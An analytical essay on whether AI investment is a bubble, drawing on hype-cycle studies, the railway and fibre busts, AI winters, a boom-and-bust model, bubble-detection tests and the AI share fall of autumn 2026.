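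Acemoglu's inputs are the most out of date. They come from experiments with early chatbots, whereas OpenAI's agents now succeed at nearly half of research tasks that take its staff two to four hours. Acemoglu expected AI to produce a saving of 0.66 per cent over ten years, which in a $30 trillion economy is about $200 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI already had combined revenue running at $108 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because some of that money comes from consumers and from other countries. But businesses don't usually go on paying more for a tool than it saves them, so 0.66 per cent is probably too low unless much of this spending is a mistake, as Zitron believes.

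Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about self-improving AI have weakened too. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic makes that claim harder to defend, although the estimated feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan made his position explicitly conditional, saying the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

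The evidence on judgement is more favourable to them. Their August essay, listed in *At a glance*, concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but that the papers' authors rejected both results. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects models to become superhuman at some engineering within a few years without becoming dramatically different in nature. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, disagrees. He thinks the singularity is in its early stages and that AI sometimes works at the frontier of science on its own.

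Better judgement in the next models would remove this support, but it wouldn't refute the claim that deciding and delivering resist automation for reasons other than capability. Benchmarks don't measure how long a hospital takes to redesign its wards or whether a court will accept a contract that no human has read, so the 2026 results are not evidence for or against those other reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't give much of a calculation to support "decades". They call their forecast a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Four stages of five years each would take twenty years in sequence, but perhaps ten if they overlapped. The choice between those figures depends mainly on how long earlier technologies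 took.

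## Do new technologies really go through hype, disappointment and delayed impact?

Some do, but probably only a minority. People who expect an AI bust followed by a transformation usually point to railways and the internet, which both recovered from crashes. These cases show that the sequence can happen. Estimating how often it happens requires also counting the technologies that spread without a crash and the ones that crashed and never recovered.

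### Looking for the curve in data

Gartner's curve began as an informal observation. According to the technology writer David Gerard, Fosdick, who drew the earlier version, admits that he never put numbers on it. Companies loved the curve, but researchers had hardly managed to verify it when *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* appeared in 2014. Its test used publications about the light-emitting materials now in phone screens and produced roughly the right shape, but the number of papers scientists publish doesn't measure the public's expectations.

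*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. It compared Gartner's account of three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles and internet searches. The paper strongly criticized Gartner's method and urged the company to base it on an explicit mathematical model. Three technologies are too few to show how often the curve holds.

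One problem with the curve is that it adds an early bump of excitement to a slow S-shaped rise in how well the technology works, so a technology can be high on the chart for either reason. The interaction between the two should determine how fast and severe the boom and bust are, but *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) points out that researchers have only sketched this relationship.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for technologies that had gone through the cycle and found that the reports were inconsistent with one another. They suggested keeping the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, but building it into other models of how technologies age.

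None of these studies produced a simple count. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany tried to produce one in 2016 by reviewing two decades of Gartner's charts. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which is now commonplace, and "emergent computing", which vanished. It also included speech recognition, which seemed almost ready but took decades longer, as Mullany recalls in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016).

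The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended his work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten don't come back. If every technology that climbs out ends up in wide use, the two estimates together imply that out of 100 technologies:

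- 20 fall into the trough and recover;
- 30 fall into the trough and don't;
- 50 never fall into it, either because they spread steadily or because they never get that far.

Cloud computing, solar power and social media all spread without a general bust, although individual companies such as Myspace failed.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing the opposite, that most of them go through all five stages. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), uses Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017 as its data. Gartner puts every technology somewhere on the curve, so its placements can't easily reveal one that doesn't follow the curve. Gerard gives the example of the smartphone, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having had a peak. Ten years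 of charts are also too few if a full cycle takes 10 to 30 years, an estimate that The Irish Times reports. The Economist's tally deserves more weight because it is at least based on whether people ended up using the technology.

Still, its numbers depend on the judgement of Gartner's analysts, who decide where to place each technology, and their judgement can differ from what people are doing. In Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI, none of the 30 technologies had reached the plateau of productivity, according to the Digital Today reporter Chi-gyu Hwang. But when three researchers looked for signs of disillusionment in venture investment, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage, they found that generative AI was mostly still gaining momentum. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes their results as the opposite of what the hype cycle predicts.

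If there is an AI bust, the tally gives a starting estimate of 40 per cent for the chance of a recovery. That is too low if recovery only means wide use, because AI already has hundreds of millions of users, but it may be far too high if recovery means transforming the economy, which almost nothing on Gartner's charts has done.

### The busts that people forget

If only four in ten technologies recover from a bust, the most likely reason people believe nearly all of them do is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose 100 technologies go bust and 40 recover. Forty years later, people remember all 40 because they use them, but they remember only six of the 60 that failed. Of the 46 they remember, 40 (87 per cent) recovered.

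Home 3D printing is one of the failures. In the early 2010s enthusiasts expected every household to print its own spare parts and toys. Shares in 3D Systems, a leading maker of 3D printers, lost more than 90 per cent of their value between early 2014 and early 2016. Engineers and dentists kept using the printers, but most households never wanted one. Someone tallying hype cycles could count this as a recovery, even though the prediction about households was wrong. AI could also find lasting uses but fall short of the larger predictions.

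The "semantic web" is harder to classify. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and two colleagues described a future in which publishers would label their pages so that software agents could understand them and book a patient's medical appointments. Few publishers added such detailed labels. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* raises the possibility in its subtitle that this was a forgotten wave of AI. Today's AI agents can do some of what Berners-Lee described, but they do it by reading ordinary pages, with little help from such labels.

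Such a tally can also be biased the other way, toward counting too many failures. A technology sometimes changes its name as it leaves the trough, so a search for the old name would miss its recovery. A technology that hasn't recovered may also only need more time, as with AI, which a tally made in 1995 would probably have listed as a failure.

### Railways in the 1840s and fibre around 2000

The two favourite examples fit the pattern, but they differ a lot in scale and in how long the benefits took to arrive. The figures for investment, general share prices and timing are approximate.

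| | British railways | US telecoms and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly investment | About 7% of national output, in 1847 | A little over 1%, in 2000 (telecoms only) |
| Fall in share prices | About two-thirds, 1845–1850 | 78% for the Nasdaq, 2000–2002 |
| What stayed in use | Nearly every line that companies built | Cables and their ducts, though much of the fibre lay unused for years |
| Time from crash to wide benefit | Under five years | Five to ten years, for fast home internet |

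Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies both episodes, calls the railway mania the largest technology bubble in history, measured by real investment relative to the economy. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* he says the railway companies underestimated their costs and building times and expected revenue far too soon. Shareholders did terribly, but revenue from the finished lines covered their running costs, so trains kept running regardless of what the track had cost to build. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843 and 6,000 by 1850. Odlyzko says this network was built "on the bodies of the investors", and many people partly credited it for the long boom that followed.

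Railway spending peaked two years after share prices did. Companies had already signed contracts, and they could demand further instalments from people who had bought shares with a small deposit. So if AI companies keep building for a year or two after their shares fall, that won't show they have escaped a bust.

The famous failures around 2000 were online shops such as pets.com and the grocery service Webvan. The Economist counted 135 failures among big internet companies. Odlyzko points out that these firms built little beyond some warehouses, and nothing like today's data centres. The heavy spending was on fibre-optic cable, and much of it was based on a false statistic.

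Nearly everyone in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which works out at more than tenfold a year. Odlyzko noticed at the time that the evidence didn't support this. Traffic was doubling about once a year. The difference compounds very quickly:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic that builders expected | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
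| Traffic that arrived | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

A company that built for the traffic it expected three years ahead would have used less than 1 per cent of its capacity. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost at least 90 per cent of their peak value, even though traffic was doubling every year.

The fibre was still there when people wanted it. About half of American adults had broadband at home by 2007, and online video and shopping grew using cables that earlier investors had paid for. Those investors mostly didn't share in the gains. The Nasdaq didn't regain its March 2000 peak until 2015.

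The first British railway bust left the major banks more or less untouched, but the American railway boom of the 1860s and 1870s ended in the panic of 1873 and a worldwide depression. The historian Margaret O'Mara thinks the way AI companies now invest in each other resembles that American boom, and that the sums are much greater than in the dot-com years. The four biggest builders' capital spending in 2026, about $730 billion, equals 2.4 per cent of a $30 trillion US economy. That is roughly twice the telecoms peak and a third of the railway peak. Some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI, so the share spent on AI in the US is lower.

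### The AI winters

AI has had its own busts, which researchers call winters. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Other researchers promised automatic translation, and Eliza, an early chatbot, charmed the public.

Governments cut AI funding in stages. An expert committee reported to the US government in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and agencies largely stopped paying for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review for Britain's Science Research Council, which then withdrew support from most university AI research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its grants in the mid-1970s.

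Work continued at a few universities. Researchers at Stanford wrote programs that stored the knowledge of specialists as rules. One, for example, identified bacterial infections. These "expert systems" became the next boom. By 1983 Japan, Britain and the United States all had large new AI programmes, so funding was scarce for a little under ten years.

Companies then spent heavily on expert systems and on special computers to run them. The systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their designers hadn't foreseen. The market for these computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough and cheaper. DARPA cut its AI spending again soon after, and Japan's programme ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Neural networks remained a niche technology, though by the late 1990s banks were using them to read cheques. Their big revival came in 2012,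 about 25 years after the collapse, and ChatGPT followed ten years later.

The AI winters support the claim that AI can recover from a bust, but they give much weaker support to the usual timetable. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would succeed after a ten-year trough would have been about four decades too early. The recovery also didn't help the people who funded the boom, because modern AI draws very little on expert systems or the machines that ran them. Simon's forecast was due in 1985 and still hasn't come true.

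### A model of boom and bust

Past cases can't show what would have happened with less investment. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, study this with a mathematical model in which busts arise without any outside shock. For each technology, the model tracks supply, demand and investment:

- change in supply = b × investment − d × supply
- change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ ceiling) − α × supply × demand
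- change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

The equations resemble those biologists use to model populations of foxes and rabbits. Supply uses up demand as foxes eat rabbits, and demand then grows back towards its ceiling, the size of the market. Sales attract investment, which creates more supply. The number α sets both how quickly supply uses up demand and how strongly sales attract investment. The other letters are fixed rates of growth and decay.

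For a single product with a ceiling of 100, investment falls to nothing and the product disappears if α is below 0.001. The market stabilizes if α is between 0.001 and 0.005. Above 0.005, the market never stabilizes, because each shortage attracts so much investment that a glut follows, and the glut then reduces the next round of investment.

Roman and Bertolotti then link ten technologies, each of which depends on about five others. When those others are more developed, the technology's ceiling rises, at a speed set by a diffusion rate, σ. In their formula, the safe limit for α is inversely proportional to the ceiling, so the limit halves when a market doubles in size, which is why growth becomes destabilising in the model. With α at 0.001, the linked markets settled down when σ was also 0.001, but when σ was five times higher they went into irregular booms and busts, with each boom tending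 to be bigger than the one before.

In the calm version, demand overshoots a little, falls back and levels off, which looks like a gentle hype cycle. In the violent version, demand booms and busts for a while, then collapses to zero for good. Neither quite fits the delayed-impact story, because no run ends in a crash followed by a lasting transformation.

The model can't be used to estimate how likely an AI bust is, because Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate possible behaviours and didn't fit them to AI or any other industry. To get a probability, they would need to measure α and σ for AI and find out which side of the limit the industry is on. Their main comparison with real data is that the violent version resembles sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021, but many other models could also produce a jagged line.

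Several of the model's assumptions also look doubtful for AI. All ten of its technologies are identical, and it has no prices, lenders or investors who look ahead. Demand for AI may not fade once satisfied, as hunger does, since a company that automates one task often finds others to automate. Roman and Bertolotti conclude only that a new winter is "structurally plausible", not inevitable. In their more useful robustness check, instability begins at lower levels of investment or diffusion when a few technologies have most of the connections. This matters for AI, which depends on a few chip designers, cloud companies and model developers.

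### What would be left after an AI bust

Railways and fibre turned out well in the end because their assets held their value for a long time. A strip of land between two cities is still valuable after a century. Much of the cost of fibre is in digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades, and a later owner can cheaply replace the cable inside.

Data centres built for AI have an expected life of perhaps three to five years, according to Transformer. If a chip loses value evenly over four years, it loses half its original value in a two-year slump, compared with 5 per cent for a duct with a 40-year life. Chips lose value even when unused. If each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year, an unused three-year-old chip is worth at most 46 per cent of its purchase price, because the same computing power would cost that much new (1 ÷ 1.3³).

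In August 2025 the investor Harris Kupperman estimated that the industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on its 2025 capital spending. Two months later he doubled the figure because he had underestimated how fast data centres go out of date.

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, adds that AI data centres are poor at ordinary computing and storage, and are often built far from users because land and power are cheap there. The distance probably matters less than he suggests. A reader of the Transformer article replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. A remote data centre could therefore serve most chatbot users well, though perhaps not people using live translation.

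Even Carlota Perez, whose theory many believers in a post-crash golden age rely on, doesn't accept that data centres are the new railways. For her, infrastructure opens up markets, as canals and the telegraph did. She compares AI data centres to expensive steel plants, which make a product and sell it over existing infrastructure. O'Mara is more hopeful and thinks the buildings will be worth something to someone. An AI bust would probably leave behind less of lasting use than the railway bust did. Because chips wear out quickly, a glut would at least clear within a few years, whereas unused fibre held prices down for much longer.

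Today's AI also differs from the expert systems of the 1980s, whose weaknesses became obvious while companies were still paying for them. Models have kept improving, and revenue has grown as spending has risen. That makes an AI winter like the one after 1987 less likely.

It offers less protection against a bust like the one in telecoms, where the product worked and demand kept doubling. If builders planned for two more years of fivefold annual growth, roughly the recent pace at Anthropic and OpenAI, and demand only doubled each year, they would have built for 25 times today's demand but got only 4 times. They could correct this mistake sooner than the railway companies could, since they buy chips in batches and can cancel the next batch, but much of the borrowing and many of the long leases would remain.

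## Are AI companies overpriced? The tests and the market fall of autumn 2026

When builders misjudge demand, as the telecoms companies did, their shareholders have usually misjudged it too. Investors can look for that mistake before a crash by comparing share prices with earnings, checking price movements for signs of a frenzy, or measuring how people write about the market. Researchers applied or proposed all three methods for AI in 2026, and AI shares fell sharply that autumn.

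### Prices, earnings and sales

A common valuation ratio divides a market's price by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, so that one unusual year doesn't distort the result. In January 2026, The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* reported that the S&P 500 had been more expensive on this measure only in 1999 and 2000. Relative to sales, the index cost over 60 per cent more than at the peak of the dot-com boom.

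The two comparisons differ because profit margins have risen. If investors pay 60 per cent more for a dollar of sales than in 2000 but no more for a dollar of earnings, companies must be keeping roughly 60 per cent more of each dollar of sales as profit. Whether shares are overpriced therefore depends largely on whether those margins last.

Valuation ratios are also a poor guide to when shares will fall. According to The Economist, high valuations predict low long-run returns fairly well but are useless for predicting short-run returns. An investor who sells because shares look expensive can be right that returns over the decade will be low and still miss years of gains.

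Anthropic has no earnings to compare with its price, so investors have to use sales. According to Kiplinger's *Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check*, the offer price values the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic eventually kept 30 per cent of revenue as profit and investors paid 25 times profit, it would need revenue of $200 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion, about three times its current revenue. If getting there took three years and investors wanted a return of 10 per cent a year, it would need $266 billion. Anthropic could reach that if growth stayed close to 2026's rates, but not if growth stopped soon, so the price-to-sales ratio mostly shows how much growth the buyers were counting on.

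### Patterns in the price

Other tests use the price history and try to avoid forecasting profits. Wang and Chen review two families of them.

The first looks for explosive growth. Normally, how fast a share rises next month has little to do with how high it already is. In a bubble, high prices attract buyers, who push prices up faster still. The basic equation, slightly simplified, is:

change in y = a + b × (previous value of y) + noise

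Here y might be the logarithm of a share price or a share's price-earnings ratio. If b is zero, the series wanders at random, and if b is negative, it tends to return to its average. If b is clearly positive, the series grows explosively. For example, if a is zero and b is 0.05 a month, a price-earnings ratio of 20 rises by 1 in a month and a ratio of 40 rises by 2.

Because nobody knows in advance when a bubble began, a version of the test called SADF repeats the calculation over longer and longer periods and keeps the highest score. GSADF also varies the starting date, so it can find a second bubble after the first has burst. Both can date an episode while it is still going on, but neither can distinguish a bubble from explosive growth in a company's business. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026, and a share price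 that tracked those sales would probably be flagged as a bubble. Analysts can instead test the gap between price and estimated fundamental value, but then they have to forecast profits after all.

The log-periodic model, which the physicist Didier Sornette helped develop, makes a more specific claim. Traders copy one another, so the price accelerates towards a critical time T, when a crash is most likely, and swings faster and faster on the way:

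log price = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

The B term produces the acceleration, and the C term produces the swings. With ω at 9, each swing lasts about half as long as the one before, so the peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before T. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price histories that didn't end in a crash. Wang and Chen list false positives and unstable estimates among its weaknesses. A newer version adds a measure of hype taken from text, but it may fit quirks of old bubbles that won't recur.

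Robin Greenwood and colleagues, whom Wang and Chen cite, used a much simpler test, based on how far an industry's shares had risen. An industry that had beaten the market by 50 per cent over two years had a 19 per cent chance of crashing. The chance rose to 54 per cent for industries that had beaten it by 100 per cent, and to 81 per cent for those that had beaten it by 150 per cent. Average returns after such a rise were not reliably low, though, because some industries kept climbing. For example, a 54 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent and a 46 per cent chance of gaining 60 per cent average out to a gain of 6 per cent.

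Wang and Chen conclude that the AI industry shows "localized bubble dynamics" after weighing revenue, adoption, spending and valuations in each part of it. They offer only an illustrative design for the statistical tests, so their paper can't be cited as a positive test for a bubble. They also warn about chip makers, the strongest part of the industry. Customers who fear a chip shortage may order twice what they need, which would inflate chip makers' revenue until supply catches up.

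### A bubble index from The Economist

The result that got the most attention in November came from Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, economists at London Business School and Cambridge. Their working paper, posted on the research site SSRN, is titled *Crying Wolf: Media Warnings and the Predictability of Financial Bubbles*, according to Kurir's *Svetu preti finansijski krah*.

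The economists had language models read about 796,000 articles that The Economist published between 1843 and 2013. As Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026) describes, they compared the coverage with 22 bubbles in ten countries and found five especially telling signs:

- strong speculative stories;
- warnings from regulators;
- excessive risk-taking;
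- worries about valuations;
- reports of euphoria.

They combined the signs into a monthly index and extended it to September 2026. DonanımHaber's *170 yıllık finans tarihi incelendi* says about 486,000 of the articles concerned financial markets. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 468,000, apparently the same number with two digits swapped.

The economists' preferred model put the probability of a bubble at 97 per cent for September 2026. Two alternative models, which weight the signs differently, put it at around 40 per cent. The preferred model's estimate was 89 per cent before the Baring banking crisis of 1890, 92 per cent in 2000 and 97 per cent in 2007. Wilkins reports 94 per cent for the dot-com bubble, but according to Portfolio, that figure is the chance that the index is higher in a random month from the bubble than in a random ordinary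 month.

Across all the bubbles, the index gets that comparison right only 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss, so the 97 per cent probability is hard to believe. If one month in ten falls within a bubble, September's coverage would have to be about 290 times as likely in a bubble month as in an ordinary one to raise the probability from 10 per cent to 97. An index that is wrong this often will rarely supply evidence that strong. Raising the probability to 40 per cent would require a ratio of only six.

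The 97 per cent figure is also not the chance of a crash. The "crying wolf" in the title refers to the press's false alarms. On average, coverage implied a 20 per cent chance of a severe fall within six months, but one followed only 5.7 per cent of the time. The index is meant to allow for this by measuring whether warnings are louder than usual. According to newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, when the index rose, the Nasdaq's returns over the next 12 and 24 months tended to be lower, even after the economists adjusted for valuations, interest rates and inflation. But the warnings often came months or years before the peak.

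The economists acknowledge a more awkward problem. The language models' training data included accounts of past crashes, so a model scoring an article from 1999 already had information about what happened next. The index may therefore look better at spotting old bubbles than it would have been at the time.

Some investors find the warnings reassuring, including Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK and said she took comfort in how many people were worried. Lamont replies in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* that people have usually argued about bubbles while they were in them. Newspapers were full of complaints about a "speculative orgy" in 1929, and journalists used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999.

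Lamont is right that loud warnings don't rule out a bubble, but they don't help much with timing either. Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, describes research by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on US shares that more than doubled within six months and later lost at least half their value. Talk of a bubble in Yahoo was loudest about a year before the shares peaked, and had roughly halved by the time they collapsed. A quarter of the shares in the research took more than a year from their peak to fall by half. (All of them fell in the end, because the researchers selected them for that.)

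Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, has tried to assess timing separately with an "AI Bubble Meter" that it built using Anthropic's Claude. In October the meter put bubble conditions at 83 out of 100 but possible triggers (credit growth and interest rates) at only 34. Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni’s Meter Sees AI Bubble, But No Burst Yet* reports that 54 quarters since 1965 had a similar combination. A bear market, usually defined as a fall of 20 per cent, followed within two years in 9 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent when both readings were high.

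The two-year periods that follow neighbouring quarters mostly overlap, so the 54 quarters amount to far fewer independent cases, and the 9 per cent figure is rough. The firm also found that credit and interest rates predicted the timing of past downturns better than valuations did, which seems more useful. AI companies had become much more dependent on credit during 2026.

### From cash to debt, and round in a circle

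The biggest technology companies paid for the early boom out of their profits. By 2026 their capital spending exceeded their cash flow, and they were borrowing in the bond market. Alphabet, Google's parent, sold a 100-year bond. Other borrowers used private lenders or separate companies whose debts don't appear on the parent's balance sheet.

Some of this debt ends up with people who may not know they own it. According to a report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, financiers are repackaging data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments, much as they sold subprime mortgages before 2008 (summarised in Wilkins, 2026, *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*). Kiplinger counters that today's technology leaders have stronger balance sheets than the institutions at the centre of that crisis, which is true of Microsoft and Google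 but less reassuring about their weaker rivals.

Circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes it harder to judge how safe the debt is. Money can go round like this between Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle:

1. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI.
2. OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle.
3. Oracle set out to borrow at least $100 billion to build data centres.
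4. Those data centres need AI chips, and Nvidia is the main supplier.

This isn't fraud, and it isn't necessarily foolish, because if OpenAI's customers pay enough, everyone in the circle gets paid with outside money. The problem is how investors value the sales. Suppose that for every $10 Nvidia puts into OpenAI, $6 comes back as chip orders, of which $3.60 is profit. If shareholders value Nvidia at 30 times profit, the $10 adds $108 to its market value. They are treating the $3.60 as yearly income, although Nvidia may have to invest another $10 to get it again.

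Debt makes the circle more fragile, because Oracle owes its lenders the same payments whether or not OpenAI can afford its computing bill. In September 2026 Oracle tried to delay payments on a data-centre project in New Mexico by invoking a contract clause for events beyond its control. On 8 October the cost of insuring its five-year debt reached a record 2.61 per cent a year. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that price implies a default risk of about 4.4 per cent a year (2.61 ÷ 0.6), or about 20 per cent over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge more than the losses they expect.

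Anthropic's suppliers are making a similar bet. According to DonanımHaber, by September Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in long-term spending on computing. Other accounts of its filing give a little over $500 billion across a decade, presumably because they include fewer contracts.

### From record to rout

South Korean shares fell before American ones did. The country's main share index, which two memory-chip makers dominate, lost 44 per cent in 40 days in June and July 2026 as investors worried that AI spending would slow. American shares kept rising, and the Nasdaq peaked on 6 October.

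Confidence began to slip within days. By mid-October credit was tightening, and the interest rate on two-year US government debt had risen 1.15 percentage points from its low in December. Higher rates hurt AI companies more than most because much of their expected profit is far in the future. A rise in the required return from 8 to 9 per cent cuts the present value of $100 due in ten years by 9 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for $100 due next year.

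In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters backed moratoriums on new data centres. The following week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal around him. Nvidia reported strong results and raised its revenue forecast for 2027, but its shares kept falling.

Investors hoped that Anthropic's share sale would reverse the market's fall. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, records that the shares, sold at $83, reached $115.10 soon after trading began on 19 November. They closed at $88.91 on 20 November. That day, Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent, the Nasdaq 5.3 per cent and the S&P 500 3.7 per cent. It was the Nasdaq's worst week since March 2020.

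On Monday 23 November Nvidia's board gave Huang his job back. Nvidia's shares rose 31 per cent that day and the Nasdaq 6.5 per cent, but both fell again the next morning, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nasdaq Drops 1.8% as Nvidia Tumbles 5% and Chip Stocks Retreat*. The table's figures for 20 November come from Bomey, and the later ones are calculated from the reported daily changes.

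| Date | Nasdaq, change since 6 October | Nvidia, change since 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November, close | −17.9% | −47.5% |
| 23 November, close | −12.6% | about −31% |
| 24 November, mid-morning | −14.1% | about −35% |

Nvidia recovered about a third of its losses on the day Huang returned. Some of that was probably general relief, but the recovery suggests a good part of the fall in the world's most important AI share had little to do with AI.

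Anthropic's shares briefly traded below their offer price on 24 November and were later at about $87, according to Kiplinger. At that price, people who bought in the offering had made a small profit, while those who bought at the first day's peak had lost nearly a quarter of their money.

The Economist index stops in September, so it does not cover the market fall. By 1 December commentators were nevertheless citing it as a sign that the bubble was bursting.

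### Lower prices, unchanged forecasts

Reuters reported that valuations had fallen over the autumn while analysts' expectations of earnings had barely moved. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of expected profit. That rules out the explanation that the market was reacting to news that orders had already collapsed.

The optimists' further claim that the shares simply got cheaper doesn't follow, because analysts mostly forecast the next year or two and most of a share's value can come from later payments. In the earlier example of a $200 share that pays $10 next year, with 3 per cent growth and an 8 per cent required return, the first two payments account for only about 9 per cent of the value. If investors lower their estimate of long-run growth from 3 to 2 per cent, the share falls to $167 ($10 ÷ 0.06), even though next year's forecast hasn't changed. It falls to the same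 price if they instead raise their required return from 8 to 9 per cent.

That drop of 17 per cent is almost exactly what the Nasdaq lost between 6 October and 20 November. A single point of extra doubt or caution is enough to produce it, and we can't tell from the steady forecasts which of the two it was. The forecasts could also be wrong, because Nvidia's expected earnings depend on its customers' spending plans, which those customers usually revise after their own shares fall.

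### How often do such shares halve anyway?

AI shares are volatile enough to fall sharply without any bubble. In 2024 the prices of Nvidia options, which give the right to buy or sell the shares later at a fixed price, implied a volatility of about 60 per cent a year. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated from this that the shares had about a 15 per cent chance of losing more than half their value within a year.

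The usual way to work this out assumes that the logarithm of the share price follows a bell curve. The number of standard deviations between the expected outcome and a halving is:

(ln 0.5 − r + σ²/2) ÷ σ

where σ is the volatility and r is the interest rate. With σ at 0.6 and r at zero, this gives (−0.693 + 0.18) ÷ 0.6 = −0.855, and about 20 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, the result is about 17 per cent. Todd's figure was slightly low, if anything.

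His readers objected that other option data implied much lower odds. An option to sell Nvidia at $450, about half its price at the time, had a delta of about 5 per cent. Delta is how much an option's price moves when the share price moves by a dollar, and traders often use it as a rough probability that the option will pay off. The option cost $13. If it paid off only 5 per cent of the time, it would have to pay an average of $260 when it did to justify that price, which means a share price below $200. One reader concluded that the buyers were insuring against some very strange disaster.

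The objection fails because delta is a bad substitute for probability when an option lasts a year and the share is this volatile. With a share price of $900, a volatility of 54 per cent and an interest rate of 5 per cent, the standard option formula gives a price of about $13 and a delta of 5 per cent, as the readers found, but a 13 per cent chance that the share ends the year below $450. The readers' numbers agree with Todd's quite well.

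The true odds in 2024 were probably a little lower than any of these, because people pay extra for protection against crashes. But the calculation covers only the share price at the end of the year. With the same 60 per cent volatility, the chance that the price halves at some point during the year is about one in three. Nvidia's shares had already fallen by more than half in 2018 and again in 2022, and anyone who took either fall as proof of an AI bubble was wrong.

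The market fall of autumn 2026 was unusually fast. On the same bell curve, a loss of 47.5 per cent would occur in only about one in 600 six-week periods. That figure exaggerates how unusual the fall was, because people pick the starting date after the event and real share prices jump more often than a bell curve predicts. Still, it suggests that something beyond ordinary volatility was involved. Two obvious candidates are a chief executive's resignation and an accounting inquiry.

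An investor should still adjust her opinion a little if Nvidia's shares halve. Suppose she thinks a bubble is as likely as not, and gives the shares a 40 per cent chance of halving within a year if there is a bubble and a 17 per cent chance if there isn't. A halving should then raise her probability of a bubble from 50 to 70 per cent (0.40 ÷ 0.57). The shares had nearly halved by 20 November, but two trading days later they were only about 35 per cent below their peak, which is weaker evidence of a bubble.

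## Would a crash slow AI progress?

The chips already in data centres keep running when their owners' shares fall. A crash can slow AI progress only by cutting funding for later chips and models, and that effect takes years to show.

Money matters more to AI than to many other technologies. In an online exchange with Todd, a reader points out that Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a shortage of investors would hardly have held back the iPhone. AI models, by contrast, have improved largely because companies spent far more on computing power each year and hired more researchers.

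### From share prices to better models

A fall in share prices affects AI models in five steps:

1. Funding. New shares fetch less, and lenders ask for more interest. Start-ups without profits notice within weeks.
2. Chip orders. Companies that depend on outside money postpone new orders. Large deliveries take about half a year, so the drop in deliveries comes months later.
3. Data centres. Builders shelve projects they haven't started and finish most of the others. The missing capacity would have opened one to three years later.
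4. Training and experiments. Researchers get less new computing power, so they test fewer ideas and train smaller models. This adds some months.
5. Better models. New releases improve less on the old ones than they would have done.

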